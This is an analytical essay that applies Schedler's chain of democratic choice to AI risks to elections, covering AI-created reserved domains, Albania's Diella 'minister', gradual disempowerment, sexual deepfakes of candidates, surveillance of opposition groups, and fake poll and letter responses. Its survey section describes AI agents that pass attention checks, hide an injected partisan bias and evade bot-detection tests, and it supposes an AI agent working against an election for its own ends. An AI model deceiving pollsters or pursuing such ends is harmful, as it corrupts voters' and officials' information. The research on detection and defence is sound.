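# How AI Could Subvert Each Link in the Chain of Democratic Choice

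## The seven conditions of a democratic election

A democratic election lets the members of a political community decide, at regular intervals, who will govern them. Most countries now hold elections of some kind, but in many of them the vote decides very little because the ruling party chooses its own opponents, controls what television stations broadcast, or falsifies the results. Political scientists have spent decades working out what makes an election democratic. They began long before modern artificial intelligence (AI), but the conditions they identified are still a good starting point for studying how AI could subvert an election, because each one is a point at which someone can take the choice away from voters.

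In *The Menu of Manipulation*, the political scientist Andreas Schedler (2002) called his version of that list the chain of democratic choice. It has seven links, and an election is democratic only if all seven are intact. He built it to classify countries. In the last quarter of the twentieth century, many dictatorships gave way to regimes whose rulers held multiparty elections but made sure not to lose them. Schedler thought scholars' labels for such regimes, such as "semidemocracies" and "illiberal democracies", were misleading. He divided the regimes between liberal democracy and outright dictatorship into two types. An electoral democracy runs its elections properly, even if its courts are weak or its officials unaccountable. An electoral autocracy holds elections to gain legitimacy but rigs them to avoid the risk of losing. Of 151 developing and post-communist countries in 2001, he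 counted 58 electoral autocracies, 36 liberal democracies, 32 electoral democracies and 25 closed dictatorships.

### From Dahl's three opportunities to seven links

The chain grew out of *Polyarchy*, in which the American political theorist Robert Dahl (1971) characterized democracy by a government that keeps responding to the preferences of its citizens, considered as political equals. He argued that this requires every citizen to have the chance to form preferences, express them to other citizens and the government, and have them weighed equally, whatever their content or source. Large countries need institutions to secure these chances, and each chance requires all the guarantees of the one before it, plus others. Forming preferences requires five guarantees, including free expression, alternative sources of information and the right to vote. Expressing them requires seven, and having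 them weighed equally requires eight, the last being institutions that make government policy depend on votes.

Dahl used these guarantees to rank regimes on two scales: how much open opposition they allow and how many people may take part. He kept the word "democracy" for an ideal that no large country reaches, and called the nearest real cases polyarchies. Schedler kept the three opportunities but wanted to separate democratic from undemocratic elections, so he followed a voter's choice from the office at stake to what happens after the result and asked what must be true at each stage. The table gives his seven norms, the two violations he lists for each, and one case apiece from his article.

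| Link | Stage of choice | Norm | Ways of violating it | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empowerment | What voters choose | Elections hand real decision-making power to the winners | Reserved positions (top posts stay off the ballot); reserved domains (elected officials have no say over key policies) | Taiwan until the early 1990s: voters filled local offices while the center of power stayed out of reach |
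| 2. Free supply | The range of options | Citizens may freely form, join and support rival parties, candidates and policies | Excluding the opposition; splitting it | Côte d'Ivoire: the president used a tailor-made nationality clause to keep out his most serious rivals |
| 3. Free demand | Forming a preference | Citizens can learn about the options from more than one source | Repressing civil liberties; denying rivals fair access to media and money | Mexico: the ruling party exploited its privileged access to state resources and the mass media |
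| 4. Inclusion | Who chooses | All full members of the community have equal rights to take part | Legal limits on the vote; practical obstacles to using it | Mauritania, early 1990s: persecution and expulsion of non-Arabic-speaking Black citizens |
| 5. Insulation | Expressing the preference | Citizens can vote as they wish, free of outside pressure | Intimidating voters; buying votes | Zimbabwe, 2000: systematic violence by Robert Mugabe's government against its opponents |
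| 6. Integrity | Adding up the votes | One person, one vote, honestly counted and equally weighted | Fraud; electoral rules that favor one side | Mexico: a "governability clause" secured the ruling party's majority with little more than a third of the vote |
| 7. Irreversibility | What follows | Winners take office, use its powers and finish their terms | Tutelage (unelected masters overrule the winners); reversal (the winners never take office, or lose it early) | Chile after Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship: the military stood guard over elected politicians |

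Some of these conditions are easy to confuse. Free demand protects voters while they are making up their minds, and insulation protects them afterward. A state broadcaster that ignores the opposition undermines free demand, while a boss who demands a photograph of the marked ballot undermines insulation. Empowerment concerns the powers an office has on paper, and irreversibility concerns whether its holder gets to use them. Integrity covers both the honest count and the rules that turn votes into seats, so a government can violate it without tampering with any ballots.

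### Multiplication by zero

According to Schedler, an election is democratic if and only if it satisfies all seven norms, and gross violation of one cancels out compliance with the other six. He compares this to multiplying by zero rather than adding. The reasoning is clearest in extreme cases. An honest count of the ballots adds nothing if the government has jailed every rival candidate, and even a lively campaign doesn't make an election democratic if the army ignores the result.

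Suppose an expert scores each of the seven links from 0 to 1. An election with six perfect links and one at zero averages 0.86, but the product of its scores is zero. If every link scores 0.9, which might describe a sound democracy with ordinary faults, the average is 0.9 and the product is 0.48. Multiplying therefore exposes a sham election that averaging would hide, but it also penalizes small faults heavily if every imperfection lowers a link's score. Schedler avoids this problem by reserving zero for gross violations.

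Switzerland is a hard case for Schedler. Dahl remarked in 1971 that few people would dispute that the Swiss regime was highly democratic, although Swiss women were still shut out of national elections. Excluding half the adult population is clearly a gross violation of inclusion. Schedler can partly avoid the problem because he says that democracy demands universal suffrage "in the contemporary world", which lets the standard change over time. But then whether an election with restricted suffrage scores zero depends on the decade in which it was held. Without that allowance, the rule would leave almost no democratic elections anywhere before the twentieth century. Dahl (2015), in *On Democracy*, comes close to accepting this. He writes that every earlier democracy and republic confined full political rights to a minority of adults, and that modern representative government with universal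 suffrage is so new that it needs its own name.

Other scholars reject the zero for present-day cases too. Merkel (2004), in *Embedded and Defective Democracies*, divides a working democracy into five connected parts: elections, political rights, civil rights, checks between branches of government, and the effective power of elected officials to govern. Damage to any part produces a "defective democracy". If the military keeps a veto over policy, for example, Merkel calls the regime a tutelary democracy, whereas under Schedler's rule, applied strictly, a link is broken. Merkel thinks such regimes can last a long time and that a simple choice between democracy and autocracy hides them. The disagreement is partly about words, but it has a practical side, because someone who sees a defect looks for a repair, while someone who sees an autocracy looks for a change of regime. Varieties of Democracy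 (V-Dem), a Gothenburg-based research project that scores the world's countries from expert ratings, has never chosen between the two approaches, and its electoral democracy index still has both an additive and a multiplicative part (V-Dem 2026).

Applying the zero rule depends mostly on what counts as "gross", as Schedler acknowledges. No country meets the norms perfectly, since running for office always costs money, every elected office has limits, and every electoral system disadvantages somebody. He grants that where to draw the line is a matter of judgment in context, and his later work shows how much those judgments can vary. For *Patterns of Repression and Manipulation* (2006), Schedler and his assistants sorted authoritarian elections into clean, irregular and fraudulent. Two people coded each election separately using the same rules, and they agreed on about 76 percent of the Latin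 American cases and 66 percent of the rest. Schedler's verdicts on 64 African elections differed even more from those of another specialist, Staffan Lindberg. Schedler found fraud serious enough to affect the outcome in 14 of them, while Lindberg, who asked a broader question about whether the elections were free and fair, found irregularities that changed the result in 48. The zero rule is therefore logically sound but gives little help in the middle of the range, where most disputes about real elections arise.

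### What happens when one link holds

If breaking any one link is enough, a ruler who finds one way blocked should try another. Schedler compared this idea to organ pipes, where some go up as others go down, but left open how far it was true. His one suggestive case was Mexico, where the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed for decades. When the party came under pressure to democratize in the early 1980s, it responded with electoral fraud. As reforms cleaned up the count, it relied more on state money and friendly media. When the media opened up and the contest grew fairer, local party bosses fell back on intimidating voters and buying votes, mostly without effect. Schedler did not know whether this sequence was typical or peculiar to Mexico.

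His 2006 paper was a first attempt to find out. It compares nine measures, including repression, media control, fraud, exclusion of the opposition and biased electoral rules, across 200 authoritarian elections in 57 countries between 1980 and 2002. (By then he had renamed the seventh link "decisiveness".) If rulers regularly substituted one tactic for another, a high score on one measure should go with a low score on another. Of the 36 possible pairs, 25 showed no significant relationship, and in most of the others one abuse tended to accompany another. The exception was violence, since regimes that killed and jailed more of their opponents tended to have fairer rules for turning votes into seats. Schedler concluded that rulers have considerable freedom in choosing their tactics. Hosni Mubarak's Egypt used nearly all of them, from party bans to ballot rigging, while Singapore suppressed free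 speech and skewed the electoral rules but counted the votes honestly.

A larger study found a pattern closer to the Mexican one. van Ham and Lindberg (2016), in *Choosing from the Menu of Manipulation*, examined 1,506 elections in 160 countries from 1974 to 2012. They start from a model in which a manipulator weighs the gain from each tactic against its costs:

$$U = E(G) - C_d - v\,(S_f + S_i)$$

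Here *U* is the attractiveness of the tactic, *E(G)* is its expected electoral gain, and *C_d* is the direct cost of organizing it. The last term is the penalty for getting caught. In it, *v* is the tactic's visibility, *S_f* is formal penalties such as fines or jail, and *S_i* is informal ones such as protests and lost legitimacy. Controlling the election authority is cheap and effective, so rulers should prefer it. Buying votes is expensive because it takes money and a network of local brokers, and it is unreliable because people can take the money and vote as they like. Vote buying should therefore spread when free media and independent courts make the cheaper methods risky.

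The data support much of this. As civil liberties improve, control of the election authority and bans on parties decline steadily, while vote buying first rises and only later falls. Within a given election, though, most tactics occur together, which van Ham and Lindberg describe as using everything available. Party bans are the exception, since a ruler who has outlawed the competition has less need to pay voters. Their data cannot distinguish a government's manipulation from its opponents', which limits what they can conclude about whether any one actor switches tactics.

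The best evidence that manipulators shift their effort comes from a field experiment. *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (Asunka, Brierley and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of domestic observers at polling stations during Ghana's 2012 elections. Fraud and violence fell where observers were present. Where one party dominated, it used its local network to move the fraud to stations without an observer, while in competitive areas activists moved the violence instead. The experiment showed manipulators shifting their effort to another place, but not to another link in the chain. The evidence for switching between links is weaker and consists mainly of the Mexican story and the rise in vote buying.

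Violations that count the same in Schedler's logic can provoke very different amounts of anger, and quiet ones early in the chain carry less risk for the manipulator. In *Candidate Filtering*, Szakonyi (2020) found in survey experiments that Russian voters object less to officials rejecting a candidate than to officials stuffing ballot boxes. His data on 25,935 Russian mayoral races indicate that incumbents take advantage of this by strategically rejecting credible challengers.

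### Bringing AI into the chain

Several kinds of AI system matter for elections. A large language model (LLM) learns from text and can write, answer questions and converse. Developers build chatbots on these models. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made with AI, of something that did not happen.

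Schedler wrote about incumbents, and most of the violations in the table, such as writing a nationality clause or reserving a ministry for the generals, need control of the state or the army. Van Ham and Lindberg similarly note that opposition parties have fewer ways to cheat because they usually lack the institutions, the police and the money. AI could give more options to outsiders, whether a foreign state, a campaign, or one person with a laptop. Van Ham and Lindberg's model suggests why. It holds the direct cost of each tactic constant and lets only the consequences of getting caught vary from country to country. An LLM that can do the talking that once took hundreds of paid workers would lower the direct cost, and an operator abroad has little to fear from the courts of the country he targets. But the expected gain is still zero if the messages change no votes.

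The norms carry over to AI because they describe what voters are owed, regardless of who takes it away. Subverting a link can therefore mean violating its norm, intentionally or not, whether the violator is a government, a campaign, a foreign state, a company or an AI system. Schedler allowed for this in 2006, when he added civil and ethnic war to his measures because widespread violence can ruin an election without a central plan. A chatbot that mistakenly gives thousands of people the wrong polling date similarly damages inclusion. An AI agent might also work against an election for ends that no person gave it, which scholars of rigged elections never had to consider.

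Another mismatch is that the chain is used to classify regimes by how their elections were conducted, which doesn't require estimating how likely a violation is. A faked recording that fools a few thousand voters violates free demand, but the election is still democratic because the violation is not gross. A one-in-a-hundred chance that someone will corrupt a national count is alarming, but it wouldn't change the classification unless the corruption happened. Judging the danger from AI also requires knowing, at each link, the probability of an attack, the number of votes it could affect, and whether anyone could repair the harm before the winner takes office.

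Claims about AI and elections rest on three grades of evidence, which much of the public argument mixes together. A tactic is *seen in a real election* when someone has documented its use there. It is *shown in a test or experiment* when researchers have made it work under conditions they controlled, as with the Russian survey respondents. Everything else is *argued but not observed*, including the AI agent that tries to influence an election for its own ends. Evidence that a tactic was used does not show that it worked, so its use and its effect can have different grades. Mexico's party bosses certainly bought votes, for example, but it mostly did not help them.

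A credible defense has worked against the attack in question or a close analogue, can be in place by the next election, and does not depend on the good faith of the person it restrains. Ghana's observers meet the first requirement at the stations they watched, but fraud moved to other stations, which shows that coverage matters as much as the method. In most countries, the second requirement rules out anything that needs a new constitution. Defenses that exist on paper most often fail the third. An election authority can have good rules against fraud and enforce none of them if its members answer to the ruling party. In van Ham and Lindberg's data, almost half of all elections had problems with the authority's independence, and in 37 percent the problems were serious.

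## Whether elected offices hold real power

Elections let voters choose their rulers only if the winners hold real power. This is the norm behind the first link, empowerment, and Schedler described two ways of violating it. One is to exclude the top positions from popular election, as Brazil's military regime did between 1964 and 1985 while it let voters choose a legislature. The other is to create reserved domains, policy areas that elected officials cannot control. The army kept such domains in Guatemala in the late 1980s, in Chile after Pinochet and in Turkey around 2002.

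AI matters here mainly because it could create reserved domains, which are policy areas outside elected officials' control. The claim that it could do so is supported mostly by argument. Governments have delegated parts of public decisions to AI systems, and Albania has given a chatbot the title of minister. But there is no well-documented case of an elected government trying and failing to take a policy back from an AI system.

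### How delegation could become a reserved domain

An elected government can delegate decisions without violating the norm, as long as the next government can take them back. Governments leave interest rates to central banks and benefit claims to civil servants, for example. A parliament that dislikes its central bank can usually rewrite the bank's mandate, and it can find plenty of economists who know how to set interest rates.

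Suppose a welfare ministry buys an AI system to judge disability claims. At first the system drafts recommendations and caseworkers decide. They agree with most of the drafts, the backlog shrinks, and the ministry raises the number of claims each caseworker must sign in a day. Soon few of them read the files. The ministry stops replacing experienced assessors when they retire, and young people don't train for a job that seems about to vanish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this last effect anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop investing in a skill before machines have fully replaced it.

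Ten years later a party wins an election on a promise to judge claims more generously. Its minister has full legal authority over the policy, but nobody on the staff can say how the system weighs a claim or which claims a new instruction would change. Going back to human assessors would take years of hiring. The minister can ask the supplier to adjust the system, but can check the result only with another AI system. Unlike the Chilean generals, nobody here wanted to limit the power of elected officials, and each step looked sensible when the ministry took it.

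There is a good argument that AI would instead give elected officials more power. Civil servants often delay a new government's changes, whereas a minister could rewrite an obedient AI system's instructions in an afternoon. Kulveit and colleagues concede part of this, listing the promise of greater control as one reason states will adopt AI. Whether AI increases or reduces elected officials' power depends on whether they can tell that the system has done what they asked, which requires people who still know how to do the work.

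### What AI systems have decided so far

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved some of these steps. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and passed high-scoring ones to an official for review. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official got no information about why the model had flagged a case. The official therefore could not properly check the model's output. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, for reasons that went well beyond the model, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. But the model never became a reserved domain, because the state could stop using it and did.

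In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a chatbot on the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the presidential decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called Diella "just a chatbot", and DW found no evidence that it had any real part in decisions.

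The plans are more ambitious. According to DESIblitz, a web magazine, officials intend Diella to help them at four stages of public purchasing: drafting the terms of reference, setting eligibility criteria, fixing price ceilings and checking documents. A human expert is to sign off each stage. In a speech published as the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new system. Diella would keep a file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, and would oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. He also promised that humans would still make the decisions, which is hard to reconcile with Diella's planned role because setting the eligibility criteria and the price ceiling does much to determine who can win the contract.

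Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concern Diella. On 8 October 2026, a majority of the court refused. *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that the judges held that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. They also held that the provisions had no constitutional effect of their own to review, and that the lawmakers lacked standing to bring a dispute between state powers. Diella therefore has no legal power. Any influence it gains in practice belongs to the prime minister's office, and these lawmakers could not get a court to examine it.

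Some critics think the real function of the Diella avatar is to hide the people behind it. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called it a smokescreen for embezzlement. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, relaying the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. If the critics are right, Diella is a new cover for an old kind of corruption and tells us little about machines taking power from elected officials.

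### Dependence on a few suppliers

Elected officials can also lose control of a policy because the state does not own the system that carries it out. DESIblitz reported that Albania's National Agency for Information Society built Diella with Microsoft by fine-tuning, or further training, a model from the American company OpenAI. A supplier in that position could raise the price, withdraw the model or alter its behavior, and a government without a substitute would have to accept the change. The supplier need not have a political aim. An update that made a model slightly stricter about incomplete paperwork would change thousands of decisions without any official asking for it.

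Recent events in the United States suggest that the state controls AI companies, at least in their home country. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, describes these events. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced Claude models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

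An elected administration overruled two of the strongest AI companies without a new statute, which is the opposite of a reserved domain. This showed that Washington can stop an AI product, but it has never had to show that it can do without one. A smaller country can do neither. Any foreign ministry that had built its work on the withdrawn models would have depended on the decisions of a government its own voters did not elect. Companies can also try to shape the state from inside through campaign money, which bears on the second link.

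### If governments need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument, which would apply even if every ministry kept firm control of its software. States need people to work and pay taxes, to serve in the police and the army, and to staff the offices and courts. A ruler who treats these people badly enough loses revenue, or finds that soldiers won't follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than voting to keep governments responsive, and that its importance is hard to see because states have always depended on their people.

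Some researchers expect AI to weaken the power of elected offices in several ways. If AI systems do most of the work, governments will rely on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to educate citizens or keep them content. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove the officers who might refuse an order, which also bears on the danger of a coup, discussed under the seventh link. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complicated for citizens to follow. Elections would continue, but less and less would depend on them. This could happen without any plot by AI systems, since agencies and companies adopt AI because it works better, and those that hold back lose out to those that don't.

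The main historical evidence is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar income and taxes its people lightly. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in where the government gets its money. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to work, police the streets and run the ministries, and that no oil state has been able to do without them all. That is true, but it also means that the analogy fails for the most alarming part of their prediction, a state that no longer needs its citizens for any of this work.

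*Gradual Disempowerment* considers the objection that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. It replies that influence between these systems can do harm as easily as good, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape law and public attitudes. Correcting one system can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it repairs the economic damage but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. These examples show that such checks can fail, but not that they will, since influence between the systems can also correct harm.

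In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes the forecast on other grounds. He says that Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, organize and fight over it, and so change the course of a technology. Opposition is already visible in a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, cited by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, which found that 57 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a country that holds back on AI becomes weaker than its rivals, so resistance works only if many countries join in.

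Jedlička's objection weakens their prediction more than the mechanism they propose. A state that needs its citizens less would plausibly listen to them less, but nobody knows how far this would go or whether voters would stop it. Some of it is measurable. Kulveit and colleagues report that labor's share of American output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so the tax base had barely begun to erode when they wrote.

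### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies took up the argument. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, saying it is hard to justify a human driver once statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

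Rivals took the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had argued in an October lecture that the industry already expects AI to take growing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share a sense that this is inevitable but not a belief that it is good, and he urged his audience to reject that view.

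Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that letting AI govern society is different from letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that he had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject.

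The executives on both sides publicly oppose rule by AI, and their companies all build systems that automate more and more work. Amodei's distinction is reasonable for a car, but it does little to protect elected offices. An AI that judges every disability claim for ten years, when nobody else still knows how, is much closer to governing than one given the task of judging a single claim.

### Which defenses would work

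The easiest defense to enact is a law that names a human decision-maker. Albania in effect has one, and voters there know to blame Rama. But as the Dutch reviewers show, an official who can't see the reasons for a recommendation can do little more than sign it. Kulveit and colleagues regard requirements for human oversight as mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the harder people will work to get around it. A stronger rule would make the agency decide a random share of cases without the system, which would keep staff in practice and show how often they and the system disagree.

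A right to appeal doesn't rely on the agency's good faith, but it does rely on the courts. The highest Dutch administrative court backed the tax authority's harsh reading of the benefit rules until 2019, while parents kept losing their cases. Albania's lawmakers never got a ruling on what Diella may do. Appeals are much more useful if the law specifies who may bring them and requires the agency to give reasons. Even then, they only correct individual decisions and don't help a minister who wants to change the policy.

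Contracts could help that minister. A ministry can insist on owning its records and written criteria, on notice before the supplier changes the model, and on a yearly trial of a competing system on the same cases. It can put these terms into its next contract, well before an election, and enforce them in court. These terms are still unproven against a supplier of AI for public decisions, and they fail if all the alternatives come from one country that can cut them off together. They also do nothing about a government that likes having a system nobody else can inspect.

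Legislators are supposed to check that kind of government, but they are weakest where they are most needed. When Rama had Diella's video address shown in parliament in September 2025, the sitting broke up within minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had debated an avatar instead of the government's program. *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, reports that the government also planned to give members of parliament 83 AI assistants by the end of 2026, to brief them on sessions they had missed and suggest replies in debate. Members who relied on them would be questioning the government with a tool it had supplied. An independent audit office with its own engineers and a legal right to test the system would be a better check, provided that the ruling party does not appoint its head.

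## Who can run and what reaches the agenda

Even when elected offices hold real power, voters can choose only among the candidates who run and the policies those candidates take up. The second link, free supply, protects those choices from rulers who exclude or split their opponents. Schedler's examples of the worst form of exclusion, murder or attempted murder, are Togo in 1991 and Armenia in 1994. His example of splitting is Kenya, where President Daniel arap Moi harassed or bribed the leaders of new parties until the parties broke up.

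AI makes some of the methods Schedler lists easier to use. It also gives manipulators a method he did not list: forging the signals politicians use to judge what the public wants. If parties believe nobody cares about an issue, they will leave it out of their campaigns, and voters who do care will have no party to choose.

### Harassment that keeps people from running

People deciding whether to run for office weigh their chance of winning against the burden on themselves and their families. Sexual deepfakes add to that burden, and they are very cheap to make. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, describes "nudify" apps that turn an ordinary photograph, such as a campaign portrait, into a fake sexual image within seconds. Many of these apps don't work on pictures of men. An LLM could also write thousands of differently worded threats to one candidate, which used to take many people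 or a great deal of time. Politicians who receive threats usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote them, so large-scale automated harassment of candidates has been suggested but not observed.

In July 2026 the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation searched 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes for 5,872 members of the EU's national parliaments. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) reports that the search found 138 women and nine men, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. Only 38 of them had an explicit deepfake online at the time. The rest appeared on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's name and photographs next to links to tools for making such images. Ministers and party leaders appeared more often than junior members. In the United States, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found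 more than 35,000 instances of deepfake content depicting 26 members of Congress on pornographic sites. According to The Star's *‘Form of violence’: Deepfake porn is being used to target women politicians* (2025), 25 of the 26 were women.

Deepfakes add to a larger volume of ordinary abuse. In a survey of more than 640 women in public roles in 119 countries, 6 percent had faced deepfakes or manipulated images, and 27 percent had received unwanted sexual advances or images (reported by Euronews, 2026). The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU, 2026) surveyed 519 members of parliament worldwide, and 71 percent reported violence from the public, online or offline. An earlier IPU study (2025) of Asia and the Pacific found that women in opposition parties reported more psychological and sexual violence than other women in parliament. This is consistent with some of the abuse being meant to weaken the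 opposition, though the survey can't establish who was behind it.

It is much harder to establish how many people this keeps out of politics. *Violence against women active in politics in the EU* (Zamfir, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, concludes that violence discourages many women from entering politics. EDMO writes that fake sexual images have driven many of their targets out of public life. But surveys of sitting members miss anyone who lost, quit or never ran, and they may overstate the abuse if its victims are more willing to answer. In Northern Ireland, a fake sexual video of Cara Hunter, a member of the regional assembly, spread on WhatsApp a few weeks before the 2022 election. She stayed in the race and kept her seat by 14 votes. Another candidate might have withdrawn, and Hunter would have lost if the video had put off 15 more of her voters.

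### Finding the opposition before it organizes

Moi's tactic depended on good information. To split a party before it becomes dangerous, a government has to know who its organizers are, whom they talk to, and which of them it could buy or frighten. Secret police used to learn this from informers and from officers who read private mail, and the number of officers limited how many citizens they could watch. Facial recognition can now identify people in footage of a rally. Other software can combine phone records, travel bookings and online contacts to find the few people who connect one group to another, and an LLM can read every public post in any language and pick out those that mention a meeting. AI may also help unmask anonymous critics, which matters for the secrecy of the ballot.

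Some of the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's reports on its own users. In February 2025 it said it had banned accounts that worked on code and sales material for a tool meant to send Chinese security services live reports on protests in Western countries. In October 2025 it described a user who wanted help with a proposal for matching transport bookings against police records, to give warning when "high-risk" Uyghurs traveled. In February 2026 it reported that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against dissidents abroad, in which operators posed as American immigration officials. OpenAI mostly saw drafts and descriptions, so these cases are stronger evidence of what officials and contractors wanted than of what their systems could do. A government can also avoid such bans by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

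Unlike China, Hungary holds competitive national elections. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended them. Budapest's opposition mayor, Gergely Karácsony, hosted the June march anyway as a city event. A record crowd came, and the police later announced they would not fine the participants. Even if facial recognition can identify a hundred thousand marchers, punishing that many voters is politically risky for any government that faces an election. Twenty people founding a party branch in a small town lack the protection of numbers. Intimidation on that scale leaves little public trace, which is one reason that evidence of AI breaking up an opposition party in a competitive system is still missing.

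### Forged opinion polls

Between elections, politicians learn what the public wants from opinion polls, letters, emails, and comments on proposed rules. Polls also affect who can compete, since donors use them to decide whom to fund and broadcasters use them to decide whom to invite to debates.

Most polls are now conducted online, and pollsters have long assumed that a coherent answer comes from a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested this assumption by building an AI agent that takes surveys by itself. For each survey, the agent received an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party. One part of the program read the questions from the web page. Another, running on OpenAI's o4-mini model, chose answers that suited the invented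 person and were consistent with earlier answers. The program then entered them with human-like mouse movements, pauses for reading and typing mistakes.

Westwood gave an AI agent 20 kinds of attention check, the questions pollsters use to catch careless people and simple bots, and ran each one 300 times. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It declined 97.7 percent of the tasks that an AI finds easy and most people find impossible, such as writing code in FORTRAN. It also did worse at naming state capitals when it posed as someone with less education.

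With one added sentence telling it to favor Republicans, the agent chose the Republican candidate for 2028 in 97.3 percent of trials, up from 38.3 percent. When told to favor Democrats, it did so in 1 percent. Its answers about which party it belonged to barely changed, so a pollster who adjusted the sample for party membership would not have noticed the bias. A few fake answers can change who leads a close poll. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so adding 17 fake supporters of the rival would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed who was ahead in seven leading national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. He did not insert any into a live poll, and he notes that an attacker would also need accounts on the panel and would have to be selected for the poll.

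Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents among respondents on seven online platforms. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person to see which ones real people fail. Five tests worked well, including a check on typing rhythm and instructions hidden in transparent text that only a machine would read. The share of online respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 percent of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed were probably humans who looked up or pasted in their answers.

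Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat and conflate separate risks. PNAS rejected their letter, and one of them works for Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, also co-authored by Prolific employees, that found chatbots were not yet infiltrating survey data. Natalia Pinzón, an outside specialist, called the study rigorous but said organized human fraud is also part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues' figure for Prolific supports the company's position, at least on its own platform.

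Zhang and colleagues' most reassuring result is weaker for politics than for science. Every agent whose designer did not know the tests failed them. One designer who knew them all built an agent that the tests never caught, although it did not attempt one of the five. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants were paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money with it, but a campaign or a foreign state does not need to. At that price the 52 answers in Westwood's hardest case would cost about $320, so the main obstacle is getting the accounts. Nobody has yet documented an actor who used AI agents to move an election poll.

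### Forged letters and public comments

Forging constituents' mail with AI has been tested in the field. In 2020 the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner took letters that students had written on six issues, including gun control and health care, and used them to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, to write more. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that the two researchers sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by students and half by the model. In an account for Brookings, the researchers said legislators answered the students slightly more often, with a gap of 2 percent overall and none on three of the six issues.

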